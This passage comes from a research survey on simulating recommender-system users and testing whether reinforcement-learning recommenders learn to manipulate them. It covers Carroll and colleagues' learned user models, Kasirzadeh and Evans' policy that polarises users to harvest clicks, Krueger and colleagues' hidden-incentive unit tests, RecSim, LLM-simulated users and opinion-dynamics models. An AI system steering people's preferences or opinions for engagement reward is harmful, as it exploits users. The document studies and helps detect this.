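The model's estimates for the penalised policy were fairly accurate. For the unpenalised policy, it underestimated both the engagement gained and the harm done. Judged by the model's estimate of users' natural preferences, this policy even looks mildly good for them. A likely reason is that the policies that generated the training data never pushed users in one direction for long, so the data contained few users whose preferences had shifted as far as they did under the unpenalised policy.

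The model still ranked the penalised policies above the unpenalised ones, including a further pair that Carroll and colleagues trained entirely on the learned model. It swapped only the two penalised policies, whose true sums were close (16.05 and 15.52). But for the unpenalised policy trained on the model, it estimated a score of 1.48 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.83. A company that used the model to choose between policies would have chosen well, but if it had approved every policy with a positive estimated score by natural preferences, it would have approved this policy too.

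Recent comparisons with real users show a similar pattern. *UserArena* (2026) tested eight simulators on two ranking policies that a live experiment on a shopping service had already compared. All eight agreed with the live experiment on which policy had the higher click-through rate, but their estimates of the difference ranged from 0.4 to 215 per cent of the real one, with the closest at 71 per cent. This kind of check works for clicks but not for preferences, which a live experiment can't measure.

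Newer simulators are more elaborate than the one from 2022. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user three hidden states that change over time, to capture effects such as fatigue, mood and shifting preferences, and calibrates the users' behaviour to real interaction logs. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a learned model that can simulate a user over ten rounds of recommendations. When the researchers changed some of a user's past five-star ratings to one star, the predicted interest in related items fell sharply. This check shows that the model responds to a user's history, but not that it correctly predicts how recommendations change people's tastes.

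### Two smaller tests

In the experiment by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a policy strengthens users' political leanings and then collects their clicks. There are five users: strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. The strong-left user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of all others. Each right-wing article multiplies this user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance cannot exceed 75 per cent.

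Suppose the policy starts with one right-wing article and shows left-wing articles for the remaining 29 steps. It loses 0.3 clicks on average by showing the right-wing article. It recovers that loss if the user's chance of clicking on each later article rises by just over one percentage point, so even a weak hardening effect makes the strategy worthwhile.

Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. They chose a version that provably approaches the best policy, because a more powerful but less reliable algorithm might have produced a harmless policy even though a manipulative one earned more. They rewarded only clicks, not polarisation. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, instead rewarded agents for manipulating users, which tests whether manipulation is feasible,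 not whether it arises without such a reward.

The centrist is a useful control because no article can harden a centrist's views, and the policy did not use the strategy on that user. The researchers also tested the trained policy on four users who were not in its training, including one who clicked on half of all left-wing articles and very few others. The policy used the same strategy on them. However, the new users followed the same rule of polarisation as the training users, so the result gives little evidence about people who respond to opposing views differently.

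A much simpler policy did about as well. It recommended ten articles at random and then stayed with the source that had the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to the manipulative policy when a safer one would have earned a similar reward. But the simple policy is an imperfect baseline, because about a third of its random recommendations to a left-wing user are right-wing articles. These accidentally harden the user's views, and the policy then benefits from the change.

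Comparing horizons raises a separate problem, because a policy trained with a discount of 0 may not really be myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, devised what they call unit tests for this, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. In one of them, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

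| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by half a point immediately and lowers it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is like giving up a click today to have a more profitable user tomorrow. A myopic agent should defect, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

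Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. Agents often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, but those that had recently cooperated tended to have higher scores at the time of selection. A company that regularly tries several versions of its recommender and keeps the most successful ones may have the same problem.

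Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs, even with a discount of 0 and no selection between agents. An agent that usually repeats its last choice mostly gets 0 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects, so cooperation can appear to give the higher immediate reward. The agents failed only from a particular starting point and otherwise always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader. The recommender's task was to predict which type of article a reader would click on. Readers became more interested in any topic the recommender placed at the top, and they visited more often if they liked what they saw. With population-based training, the predictions became accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. In a typical run, one type of reader made up the whole audience after a few hundred steps. A service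 can end up with users who are easier to predict because the others have left, even if nobody's interests have changed. The 2022 experiment could not have detected this, because its users never leave.

The researchers tried to prevent these effects by rotating the recommenders between separate copies of the environment, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier actions. This largely solved the problem in the unit tests but not in the news simulation, so a fix that passes a simple test still needs testing in a more realistic one.

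### A checklist for designing a test

- Include a baseline policy that cannot plan, such as a random recommender, and a competent one that has no way to profit from changing users. The cleanest version of the second comes from repeating the training with the users' preferences frozen.
- Compare policies that differ only in their horizon, and use several horizons. Check separately that the myopic policy is really myopic.
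- Record the ground-truth state at every step, including who has stopped using the service. If a learned user model replaces the true state, test it first on simulated users whose preferences are known.
- Choose the yardstick before training, and report each score separately next to engagement. A single sum can hide a large loss by one set of preferences behind a gain by another.
- Test the trained policy on held-out users. Some should start with different tastes, and others should change their tastes by a different rule.

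## What do recommender simulation platforms model about users over time?

The simulated users described so far were written for particular experiments. Simulation platforms supply reusable parts, so researchers can create a new kind of user without rebuilding everything else. Their designers mostly wanted to develop better recommenders, not to detect manipulation. The platforms differ in what can change about a user and who can see the change.

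### How RecSim works

RecSim, Google's platform, has a user model, a document model and a choice model. The user model draws each new user from a distribution that the researcher specifies, and it contains the transition model. The document model draws the items available for recommendation, which RecSim calls documents even if they are videos or songs. A separate program, the simulator, passes information between these models and the recommender, which RecSim calls the agent. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *RecSim: A Configurable Simulation Platform for Recommender Systems*, describe each round in six steps:

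1. The simulator asks the user model for the user's state and the document model for a set of candidate documents.
2. It sends the agent the candidates and the observable part of the user's state.
3. The agent returns a slate.
4. The simulator passes the slate and the user's full state, including the hidden part, to the choice model.
5. The choice model returns a choice and any other response, such as a rating or a watch time.
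6. The simulator reports the response to the user model, which updates the user's state, and to the agent, which may update its policy.

The rounds repeat until the session ends, then the simulator draws a new user. In the 2019 version, users take turns and never affect one another.

The probability of a round is a product of five terms:

p(D_t) × p(A_t | D_t, H_{t−1}) × p(c_t | A_t, z_{t−1}) × p(z_t | z_{t−1}, A_t, c_t) × p(o_t | z_t)

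D is the set of candidates, A is the slate, H is the agent's observed history, c is the choice, z is the user's full state, and o is the part of z that the agent observes. In order, the terms are the document model, the agent's policy, the choice model, the transition model and the observation model. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the terms for all rounds. The agent never sees z, so the probability of its observations is a sum over every possible sequence of hidden states.

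The agent controls only the second term, and the researcher writes the other four. An agent can change the user only if the fourth term depends on the slate or the choice. That term can depend on the slate alone, so an item that a RecSim user saw but did not pick may still change them. A researcher can also switch the transitions off so that the user never changes, which provides the frozen-preference baseline a manipulation test needs.

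### Chocolate and kale

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, describe a user whose satisfaction with the service slowly rises or falls. Chocolate is content that attracts people immediately but lowers their satisfaction, and kale is less attractive but raises it. The hidden state is a running score, p, of what the user has been shown:

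p_{t+1} = βp_t + 1 after kale, or βp_t − 1 after chocolate

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

engagement ~ N(s × μ, σ²)

Because β is below 1, recommendations count for less as they get older. The second equation turns the score into a satisfaction level, s, between 0 and 1, and τ controls how strongly satisfaction responds to the score. Engagement varies randomly around s times μ, where μ is the item's appeal. In the paper's main experiment, β is 0.9, τ is 0.25, and μ is 8 for chocolate and 2 for kale.

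A new user with a score of 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5, so chocolate produces an average engagement of 4 and kale produces 1. If the policy shows only chocolate, satisfaction falls towards 0.08 and engagement towards 0.61 per step. If it shows only kale, they rise towards 0.92 and 1.85. Showing only kale produces more engagement per step from the ninth step, and its total overtakes chocolate's at the twenty-fourth. A myopic policy never chooses kale, because chocolate produces four times as much immediate engagement at every level of satisfaction.

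Mladenov and colleagues find that showing only kale is also suboptimal, because chocolate becomes the better choice once satisfaction is high enough. With their numbers, repeatedly showing kale twice and then chocolate once eventually yields a reward of 2.86 per step, with an average satisfaction of about 0.70. A long-horizon policy therefore raises satisfaction only as far as doing so increases the reward it can get from showing chocolate.

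These users' tastes are fixed, with chocolate always four times as appealing as kale. Only their satisfaction changes, and because it multiplies their engagement with everything, the policy gets more reward by keeping it high. The environment models clickbait well, but it can't reproduce the prank-clip example, where the policy gets more reward by changing what the viewer likes.

Mladenov and colleagues mainly study how hard it is to learn from slow changes in users. They cite live experiments in which the quality of adverts, or the diversity of YouTube recommendations, gradually changed people's behaviour over months. A single recommendation has a tiny effect on such a trend, and the policy may have to plan over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. When they added noise to the policy's observations of user satisfaction, ordinary Q-learning could barely distinguish chocolate from kale. Making the policy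 repeat each action three or five times improved its results, in some cases almost doubling them. So a policy that doesn't manipulate users in a test may only have failed to learn a slow effect that a better training method could find.

### Interests that shift towards quality

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes an interest-evolution environment in which users' tastes change. Each user has an interest between −1 and 1 in each of 20 topics. The recommender picks three documents from ten candidates, and the user chooses one or none. Users see a document's topic before choosing it but discover its quality only afterwards, so their choice depends only on their interest.

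Higher-quality documents make the session last longer. Each user starts with 200 units of time, and each document uses four units minus a bonus proportional to its quality. By the paper's formula, 200 units are enough for about 243 documents of quality 3, but only 28 of quality −3. Of the 20 topics, 14 have an average quality between −3 and 0, and six between 0 and 3.

After a user consumes a document, their interest I in its topic moves by 0.3 × |I| × (1 − |I|). It moves up with probability (1 + I)/2 and otherwise down. For example, an interest of 0.5 rises to 0.575 three times out of four and falls to 0.425 the rest of the time. Dislikes, which are negative interests, usually deepen in the same way. No step is larger than 30 per cent of the interest, so the policy can turn a mild liking into a strong one but can't change an interest's sign to make users like a topic they dislike.

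The table compares random recommendations with the best myopic and long-horizon policies, each averaged over 5,000 simulated users.

| Policy | Engagement per session | Average document quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| Long-horizon | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The long-horizon policy improved on random recommendations by about twice as much as the myopic one, which Ie and colleagues present as a success. In their summary, users may start out interested in low-quality topics, but their interests shift to better ones if the agent identifies the topics with more long-term value. The chocolate-and-kale paper is more explicit, counting influence on users' latent state, for example by creating new interests, as part of the "main promise" of reinforcement learning for recommenders.

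Yet the policy benefits from changing users, as it does in the prank-clip example, and other researchers call such a shift manipulation. The shift looks harmless here because of the word "quality". In this experiment, a document's quality is also the user's satisfaction with it, and satisfaction's only effect is to prolong the session. If the designers had called the same number "compulsiveness", the equations and results would be the same, but we would say the policy gets people hooked on the six most compulsive topics. Whether the case resembles Diana's trainer or Bob's conspiracy videos depends on what the number represents on a real service, which the simulator can't determine.

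The results are also weak evidence that interests shifted much, because the paper reports engagement and quality but not the interests themselves. Good documents prolong the session even if tastes stay fixed, so a long-horizon policy would favour them anyway. Repeating the training with fixed interests would show how much of the gain came from changes in users' interests. The paper also reports a three-week live trial on YouTube, in which a version of the method increased engagement time compared with the existing myopic system. That increase could also have occurred without changes in interests, and the fixed-interest comparison can't be run on real users.

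### What RecSim NG adds

In RecSim, the researcher sets a simulated user's parameters and runs the program to see what the user does. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the platform around probabilistic programs in *RecSim NG*. These programs also describe behaviour as a series of random draws, but software can analyse them to infer the hidden values that probably produced the observed behaviour. RecSim NG can also simulate several interacting populations, such as viewers and the people who make videos for them.

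One of the paper's examples has the following rule for changing tastes:

S_t = S_{t−1} + λ × q × (F − S_{t−1}) + noise

S is the user's position in a space of interests, F is the position of the item they consumed, q is its quality from −1 to 1, and λ is the user's sensitivity. If λ is 0.1, an item of the highest quality moves the user a tenth of the way towards it, and one of the lowest quality pushes them away by the same amount. Users tend to choose items close to their current position, but they have to choose something from the slate. This rule gives a recommender more power than the interest-evolution environment does. By recommending a series of good items, each a little further from where the user started, it could lead them to a part of the space they would never have chosen at the start.

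With the original RecSim, a researcher who had click records but didn't know λ would have to guess a value, run the simulator and compare the results with the records. RecSim NG has tools for estimating λ from the records, together with each user's probable path through the space. An estimate near zero would suggest that recommendations hardly affect tastes, but the estimate depends on the rule having the right form, including the assumption that quality determines the direction of change.

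The platform can also model what users know about the available content, separately from what they like. A researcher could use this to distinguish a viewer who has come to enjoy prank clips from one who thinks the service has run out of good documentaries.

### RecoGym, T-RECS and KuaiSim

Some platforms limit how much users can change. RecoGym, from 2018, simulates people who browse products on their own and occasionally see a recommendation or an advert. Ie and colleagues point out that the user's state can't change in RecoGym. A policy can learn what users like but can't increase its reward by changing their preferences, so good behaviour there isn't evidence that the policy would avoid manipulation.

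Lucherini, Winecoff and Sun (2021) built *T-RECS*, an open-source package for studying the long-term effects of recommenders on society, and demonstrated it by replicating two earlier simulation studies. They argue that when every team writes its own simulator, it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the model or from its code. Work on manipulation also has this problem, since most of its experiments use simulators written for a single paper.

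KuaiSim, built from a dataset of logged interactions, simulates a wider range of responses. Its users can click, watch for a long time, like, comment, follow, forward, dislike or leave. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses KuaiSim to test a new training method, after changing the rule for leaving so that session length depends on how the user responds. The paper's inspection of the simulator found that clicks varied little from user to user, while likes depended more on individual preferences. If people with different tastes click about equally often, changing their tastes would add little reward for a policy trained on clicks. A manipulation test in KuaiSim could therefore find manipulation when the reward is likes but not when it is clicks.

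### Users played by language models

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* calls the user models in RecSim, RecSim NG and RecoGym "overly simplistic". Newer platforms replace the equations in such models with a language model. The platform describes a person in a prompt, adds some of that person's memories and a list of recommendations, and asks the model what the person would do. The language model stays the same during the simulation, so any lasting change in the user has to be in the text or numbers the platform stores.

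The recommenders in the studies below either follow fixed formulas or learn to predict what users will choose next. None maximises long-run engagement. The studies can therefore show that recommendations influence simulated users, but not that a recommender learns to influence them for reward.

*User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes RecAgent, an early simulation platform. Each simulated user has a profile, which includes age, career, personality and interests, and a three-stage memory. The first stage condenses each event into a short sentence, and the second stores these sentences. If similar events recur, the memory moves to the third, long-term stage, where old and unimportant memories tend to fade. The model also draws general conclusions from long-term memories. Simulated users can search, click, chat with each other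 and post to their friends.

The platform sets the interests in each simulated user's profile at the start, so later changes in preference are in the user's memories and in how the language model interprets them. Researchers can read the memories, pause the simulation, edit a profile or interview a simulated user. But no single entry records the user's current taste, and the model generates new text to answer interview questions, which may not match the choices the model would make.

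Wang and colleagues used RecAgent to study information cocoons, in which people see less and less outside their existing interests. They ran 50 simulated users for 50 rounds and measured the variety of film categories that the system recommended. Variety fell by about 8.5 per cent from its peak, then rose again when the researchers replaced some recommendations with random ones. A second experiment came closer to measuring what users liked rather than what they were shown. After each round, the researchers asked users to rate a film that their friends were discussing. The ratings initially ranged from 3 to 8 but converged to mostly 6 and 7.

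Human judges found the simulated users' chats and posts less believable as the simulation went on, with average scores falling below 4 out of 5 by round 15. Wang and colleagues suspect that the memory had grown too large for the model to find relevant information. If a simulated user behaves differently after many rounds, the cause may therefore be poor memory retrieval rather than a change in tastes.

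Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) treat stable preferences as a sign of success in Agent4Rec, the platform described in *On Generative Agents in Recommendation*. For each of 1,000 users, a language model summarises their tastes from 25 items in their real history. A memory then records what the user watched, how satisfied they were and how tired they were, which affects when they leave. Anyone can read the taste summary and the recorded moods, but the summary isn't designed to change. PsyBer-Agent, in contrast, includes shifting preferences in its hidden state.

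Agent4Rec's users also tend to pick a similar number of films regardless of how many suit them. When the real person had watched half of the films on offer, 69 per cent of the simulated users' picks were correct, but this fell to 21 per cent when the person had watched only a tenth. Testing a policy on such users would therefore understate how much it loses by showing unsuitable films.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced a filter bubble by retraining a recommender over four rounds, during which it recommended fewer genres. The simulated users' taste summaries stayed fixed, so the result is better evidence of how the recommender responds to feedback than of how people change. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) calls the filter-bubble simulations in both RecAgent and Agent4Rec "limited in depth".

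*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces RecLoop, a platform that gives each simulated user a permanent profile based on a real person's purchase history and a second profile that changes. In each cycle, the user picks one of five products and gives a reason, and the platform retrains the recommender on everyone's choices. Every five cycles, the language model reviews the user's history and rewrites the second profile. A researcher could compare successive versions of that profile to see what changed, and check the user's stated reasons for an explanation.

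However, the published measures again describe what users were shown. Yang and colleagues compared conventional recommenders, which score each product separately, with generative ones, which produce a product's code piece by piece, as a language model produces a sentence. After 15 cycles with about 4,900 simulated buyers of office products, two users' lists overlapped on average by 0.223 for one conventional system and 0.064 for one generative system, where 1 means identical lists. Generative systems generally narrowed recommendations less, but the overlap doesn't show whether any user's tastes became narrower.

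Even the rewritten profiles would be hard to interpret. Users must pick something, so if the recommender offers only staplers, their history will show only staplers. The language model may then infer that the user has developed an interest in staplers, even though there was nothing else to choose.

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) stores each user's opinion as a number from −1 to 1. The prompt gives the language model this opinion in words, as one of 11 levels, along with how stubborn the user is. After the user reads a post, the model returns a new level, which the platform converts back into a number. Some recommendations add connections between users, while others show a post to people outside the author's network. On average, both kinds made opinions more spread out and more extreme than they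 were without recommendations, by up to 0.12 on the paper's measures.

In the opinion study, each user's opinion is visible at every step, but the rule that changes it is inside the language model. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommenders built on language models, treats a simulation's observability as a separate design issue from its fidelity. A researcher could recover much of the opinion study's rule by experiment. The users have no memory, so the model's answer depends only on the current opinion, the stubbornness, the post and whether the author is a connection. Showing the same post many times to users at each of the 11 opinion levels would produce a transition model for that post, a table of how often users move from one level to another. This wouldn't work for RecAgent's users, because their state is a growing collection of memories that hardly ever repeats.

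## How do models make preferences shift with exposure and social influence?

Many simulators assume that people come to like what they see. A simulator could just as easily assume that they tire of it or are put off by it, and different actions would earn a policy reward under each assumption. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should start from effects psychologists have observed, turn them into equations, and check in simulation that the equations behave plausibly. The paper does this for three effects.

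### Three rules from psychology

In all three rules, the user's preferences are a vector π, each item is a vector v, and the user's rating of an item is the dot product of the two plus noise. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how fast the preferences change.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things better as they become familiar. In a classic case from 1968, someone attended a course at Oregon State University covered from head to foot by a black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. The rule is:

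change in π = γ × (v − π)

Each showing closes a fraction γ of the remaining gap between the user's tastes and the item. At γ = 0.1, ten showings leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the original gap. The fraction does not depend on whether the user enjoys the item, so a user who hates sport moves towards it at the same rate as one who is indifferent.

Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what has been rewarding, as when the psychologist B. F. Skinner's rats learned to press a button for food. Curmei and colleagues base the reward on surprise, which compares an item with what the user has come to expect:

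surprise = arctan(current rating − weighted average of past ratings)

change in π = γ × |surprise| × (v − π) after a good surprise, or γ × |surprise| × (−v − π) after a bad one

(The paper reverses the subtraction in the first line, but its explanation only makes sense in the order shown here.) A dull football match pushes the user away from sport if other recent recommendations have been better, and towards it if they have been worse.

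Hedonic adaptation is the return to a usual level of happiness after a change. In the rule, tastes drift back to a fixed baseline, and the recommended item plays no part:

change in π = γ × (baseline − π)

In one of the experiments behind these rules, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented but plausible products, and each extra showing raised the rating of a product's shape by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The increase was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. The 0.2-point rise corresponds very roughly to a γ of 0.05, because it closes a twentieth of the gap to 7 for someone who starts at 3. Much of the other research on mere exposure uses meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them, so it is weak evidence about videos or news.

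For hedonic adaptation, one study found that people's happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between the tenth second and the end of the first minute, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Curmei and colleagues point out that these exposures are short. The studies also fit the equation poorly. People tired of a particular song or painting, but in the equation all tastes drift back regardless of what the user sees. Boredom with repeated content needs a different kind of model, which the next section covers. Repetition also made the paintings less appealing but the product shapes more appealing, so a designer can find experimental support for a step in either direction.

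The evidence for operant conditioning is the hardest to apply. Most of it comes from animals. In the closest human experiment, people chose between two online shops that differed in things like price and delivery time. The experiment measured what people did, and Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that treating a change in behavior as a change in what people like is an extra assumption.

### The same recommenders, different users

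Curmei and colleagues tested the rules with the same four recommenders. One picks items at random, one always shows the same item, and a greedy one shows the item with the highest predicted rating. The softmax recommender picks at random but favours items with high predicted ratings, and β sets how strongly it favours them. The recommenders estimate the user's tastes from ratings. The basic simulations use 1,000 items with two features each, and γ is 0.1 for mere exposure and operant conditioning.

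With mere exposure, the greedy recommender and the one that repeats a single item both leave the user with tastes that match one item. Under random recommendations, the effects of different items largely cancel, so the user's tastes stay weak and close to zero. Under softmax, the user's tastes keep drifting, and a higher β makes them drift more slowly and become stronger.

With operant conditioning, the user's interest grows and then collapses. Under the greedy recommender, the first item is better than expected, so the user moves towards it, rates it higher next time and is pleasantly surprised again. Eventually their expectations rise to match their ratings, and a little noise is enough to disappoint them. Because the user is now close to v, a good surprise can barely move them, but a bad one can pull them a long way towards −v. Their rating then drops below their expectations, which disappoints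 them more, and they lose interest in everything until their expectations have fallen far enough for something to surprise them again. Softmax recommenders often produce milder versions of the same cycle.

With hedonic adaptation alone, the user returns to the baseline under every recommender. Adding weak hedonic adaptation (γ = 0.01) to either of the other rules biased the wandering or oscillation towards the baseline but did not stop it.

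These patterns also appeared when the recommenders knew the user's tastes exactly, so they do not come from the recommenders' errors. Curmei and colleagues know of no evidence in the psychological literature for the oscillation. They present it as a prediction to test on a real platform, but suggest that it may come from a flaw in their formula.

Curmei and colleagues' most striking result for manipulation concerns a recommender "with momentum", which works like softmax but offers only items in the direction in which the user's tastes have just moved. They prove that, for users with fixed tastes, softmax gives the greatest possible diversity for any given level of engagement, where diversity means how evenly consumption is spread over the items. The momentum recommender does worse on such users. But when tastes shift through mere exposure at γ = 0.1, it beats softmax on both engagement and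 diversity. It keeps the user's tastes circling, so the user consumes many kinds of content and has already been prepared to like each kind when it is recommended.

Diversity is a common safeguard against recommenders that chase engagement, but here the recommender designed to shift people's tastes scores better on it. A service could therefore see both of its usual measures improve while it was steering its users. The researchers wrote the momentum rule by hand, so the result does not show that training would produce it.

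### Averaging other people's opinions

The rules so far involve only the user and the recommender. Models of opinion dynamics, which are older, describe how people change one another's minds. In the classical version, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions. This leads to consensus under mild conditions, for example if any two people both give some weight to a third. Real societies often stay divided, and in 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" for such a model to produce two camps.

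Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, add a continuing pull from the conditions that formed each person's opinion in the first place. In the form that later work uses, the pull is towards the initial opinion, and its strength g measures stubbornness:

next opinion = g × initial opinion + (1 − g) × weighted average of current opinions

In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), Hegselmann and Krause give an example with four people whose opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third never changes their mind, and the others keep a weight of between 0.2 and 0.3 on their starting opinions. They settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75, so the gap between the lowest and highest opinions shrinks from 60 points to 15. If the other three put no weight on their starting opinions, all four would end at 75. Stubbornness therefore explains why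 disagreement lasts, but not why it would grow, because nobody can end up outside the group's starting range.

In Hegselmann and Krause's own model, bounded confidence, people are no longer stubborn, but they ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Each person moves to the plain average of all opinions within a distance ε of their own, including their own. With the same four people and ε = 20, the two at 25 hear only each other and stay there, while the other two meet at 80, and the group remains split permanently. With ε = 50, the person at 75 can hear everyone and links the two sides, and all four agree on 54 after two rounds. The group splits only because people ignore distant opinions. Here too, nobody becomes more extreme than the most extreme person at the start.

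If an article counts as one more opinion to average, a recommender can move a reader in this model through a series of small steps. With ε = 20, an article at 85 has no effect on a reader at 25. But an article at 45 moves the reader to 35, close enough for an article at 55 to have an effect. If each article is 10 points further than the last, the fifth, at 85, moves the reader to 75. A test that showed users only distant content would wrongly suggest that they can't be influenced.

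*Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) shows that opinions polarise when people associate mainly with others like themselves and also give enough extra weight to whatever supports their existing view. If they simply average what they hear, associating with similar people does not polarise their opinions.

### A recommender in the loop

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, show that a recommender can shift users' opinions even if users absorb information without bias. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) counts this model among the first in which a user's opinion and the recommendations influence each other.

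A user has an opinion o between −1 and 1 on some issue, and sees one headline at a time. Its position p is either +1 or −1. The user's next opinion is a weighted average of three things:

next o = α × initial opinion + β × current o + γ × p

chance of a click = ½ + ½ × o × p

The weights add up to 1. The first equation is close to Friedkin and Johnsen's, with headlines in place of other people. Every headline has the same influence, whether or not the user clicks on it. Confirmation bias appears only in the second equation, where users click more often on headlines that agree with them. The recommender usually shows the position with the higher click rate so far, and shows the other with a small probability ε.

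Suppose a user has an initial opinion of 0.3, with α = 0.15, β = 0.7, γ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05. If the two positions appear equally often, the user's opinion settles at an average of 0.15, which is milder than at the start, and the user clicks on half the headlines. If the recommender settles on positive headlines, the opinion averages 0.6 and the click rate is 77 per cent. But a few chance clicks early on can make it settle on negative headlines. The opinion then averages −0.3, so a mild supporter has become a mild opponent. Because the click rate is still 63.5 per cent, which the recommender counts as success, it will probably keep favouring negative headlines.

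Polarisation occurs here only when users click in a biased way and the recommender follows their clicks. The recommender does not plan ahead, so the change is a side effect, like the drift under the myopic policy in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues. A long-horizon policy would gain clicks by causing it, because people with stronger opinions click more reliably. Rossi and colleagues find that extra randomness reduces both the distortion and the number of clicks. In the example, raising ε to 0.25 lowers the positive outcome from 0.6 to 0.4 and the click rate from 77 to 60 per cent.

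They also point out that their simulated user has no friends, and cite research on Facebook in which people's social connections filtered political content more than the algorithm did. Another limitation is that the model represents each headline only as a plus or a minus. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues object that such numerical models treat a calm post and an aggressive one as identical if they take the same position, whereas their language-model users reacted to the difference.

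### Moving away from what one dislikes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, put the bias into the change of taste itself. Preferences p and items q are points on a sphere, and p·q is the user's liking for the item. After each recommendation:

new p = p + η × (p·q) × q, rescaled to length 1

The user moves towards the item if they like it (p·q is positive) and away from it if they dislike it (p·q is negative). This is the main difference from mere exposure, where every showing moves them towards the item.

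When a recommender keeps showing one item, the tangent of the angle between user and item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η at each step. Suppose η is 0.1 and two users see the same item ten times. One starts 60 degrees away from it, with a liking of 0.5, and ends 34 degrees away, with a liking of 0.83. The other starts at 120 degrees, with a liking of −0.5, and ends at 146 degrees. The same item has moved them toward opposite poles. Earlier work on this rule showed that a population eventually splits in two this way even if the shared content is chosen at random.

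Personalisation prevents that split because nobody has to see items they dislike. Each user's preferences converge on the items they are shown. If there are fewer items than users, people with varied tastes come to prefer the same few items, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

A recommender also needs little information about its users to score well. The maximum score is 1 per step, and the item that starts 60 degrees away falls short of this by only about 4.5 points in total, however long the service runs. Almost any item the user mildly likes will score close to the maximum over time, because the user adapts to it. A near-maximum engagement score is therefore not evidence that a system has learned its users' preferences.

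Dean and Morgenstern next consider how a recommender can keep a user's tastes from changing. Repeatedly showing the closest available item fails, because the user's taste drifts until it matches that item. A random mixture can work, because the pulls of different items can balance. For example, if a recommender shows two items equally often, one 20 degrees to each side of the user's initial taste, the average pull keeps the taste in the middle. In this case the user's liking for each item is only slightly lower, at 0.94, than under a recommender that let the taste drift, where it could approach 1.

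The guarantee holds only if the content is rich enough for the items' pulls on taste to balance and users become less impressionable over time, since otherwise each item keeps shifting their tastes. The recommender must also know the initial taste, which it can observe only through reactions to recommendations that are already changing it. Dean and Morgenstern show that these reactions can in principle reveal the initial taste if the items shown are varied enough, but they leave a method that handles noisy ratings to future work.

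### Can an interest grow without limit?

When a model represents tastes as points on a sphere, they can change direction but not strength. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) instead represents the user's interest in each item as a separate number, which can take any value. In the self-reinforcing case, a click raises the interest by a small fixed amount and a refusal lowers it by the same amount. The chance of a click is 50 per cent at an interest of 0, 88 per cent at 2 and 99.3 per cent at 5, so once an interest is well above zero it nearly always rises.

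Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started, and prove that this happens under weak conditions. They assume only that steps have a maximum size, that the interest can always move further out, and that far from the middle it moves outward on average by more than some minimum amount. The interest in any item that keeps reappearing then goes to plus or minus infinity. In this model, the recommender affects only how fast this happens. In simulations with 100 items, of which the user saw five at a time, interests became extreme most slowly with random recommendations and fastest with a recommender that always picked the most reinforcing items. Jiang and colleagues propose continuing to explore at random and add new items, so that no item has to keep reappearing forever.

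Curmei and colleagues object that nobody has an unbounded interest in one type of content, so a model that predicts it must have the wrong dynamics. They prove that preferences stay bounded under all three of their own rules, and under mixtures of them. (They also criticise a 2021 version of the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, for borrowing its rule from economics without discussing whether the effect occurs with recommendations.)

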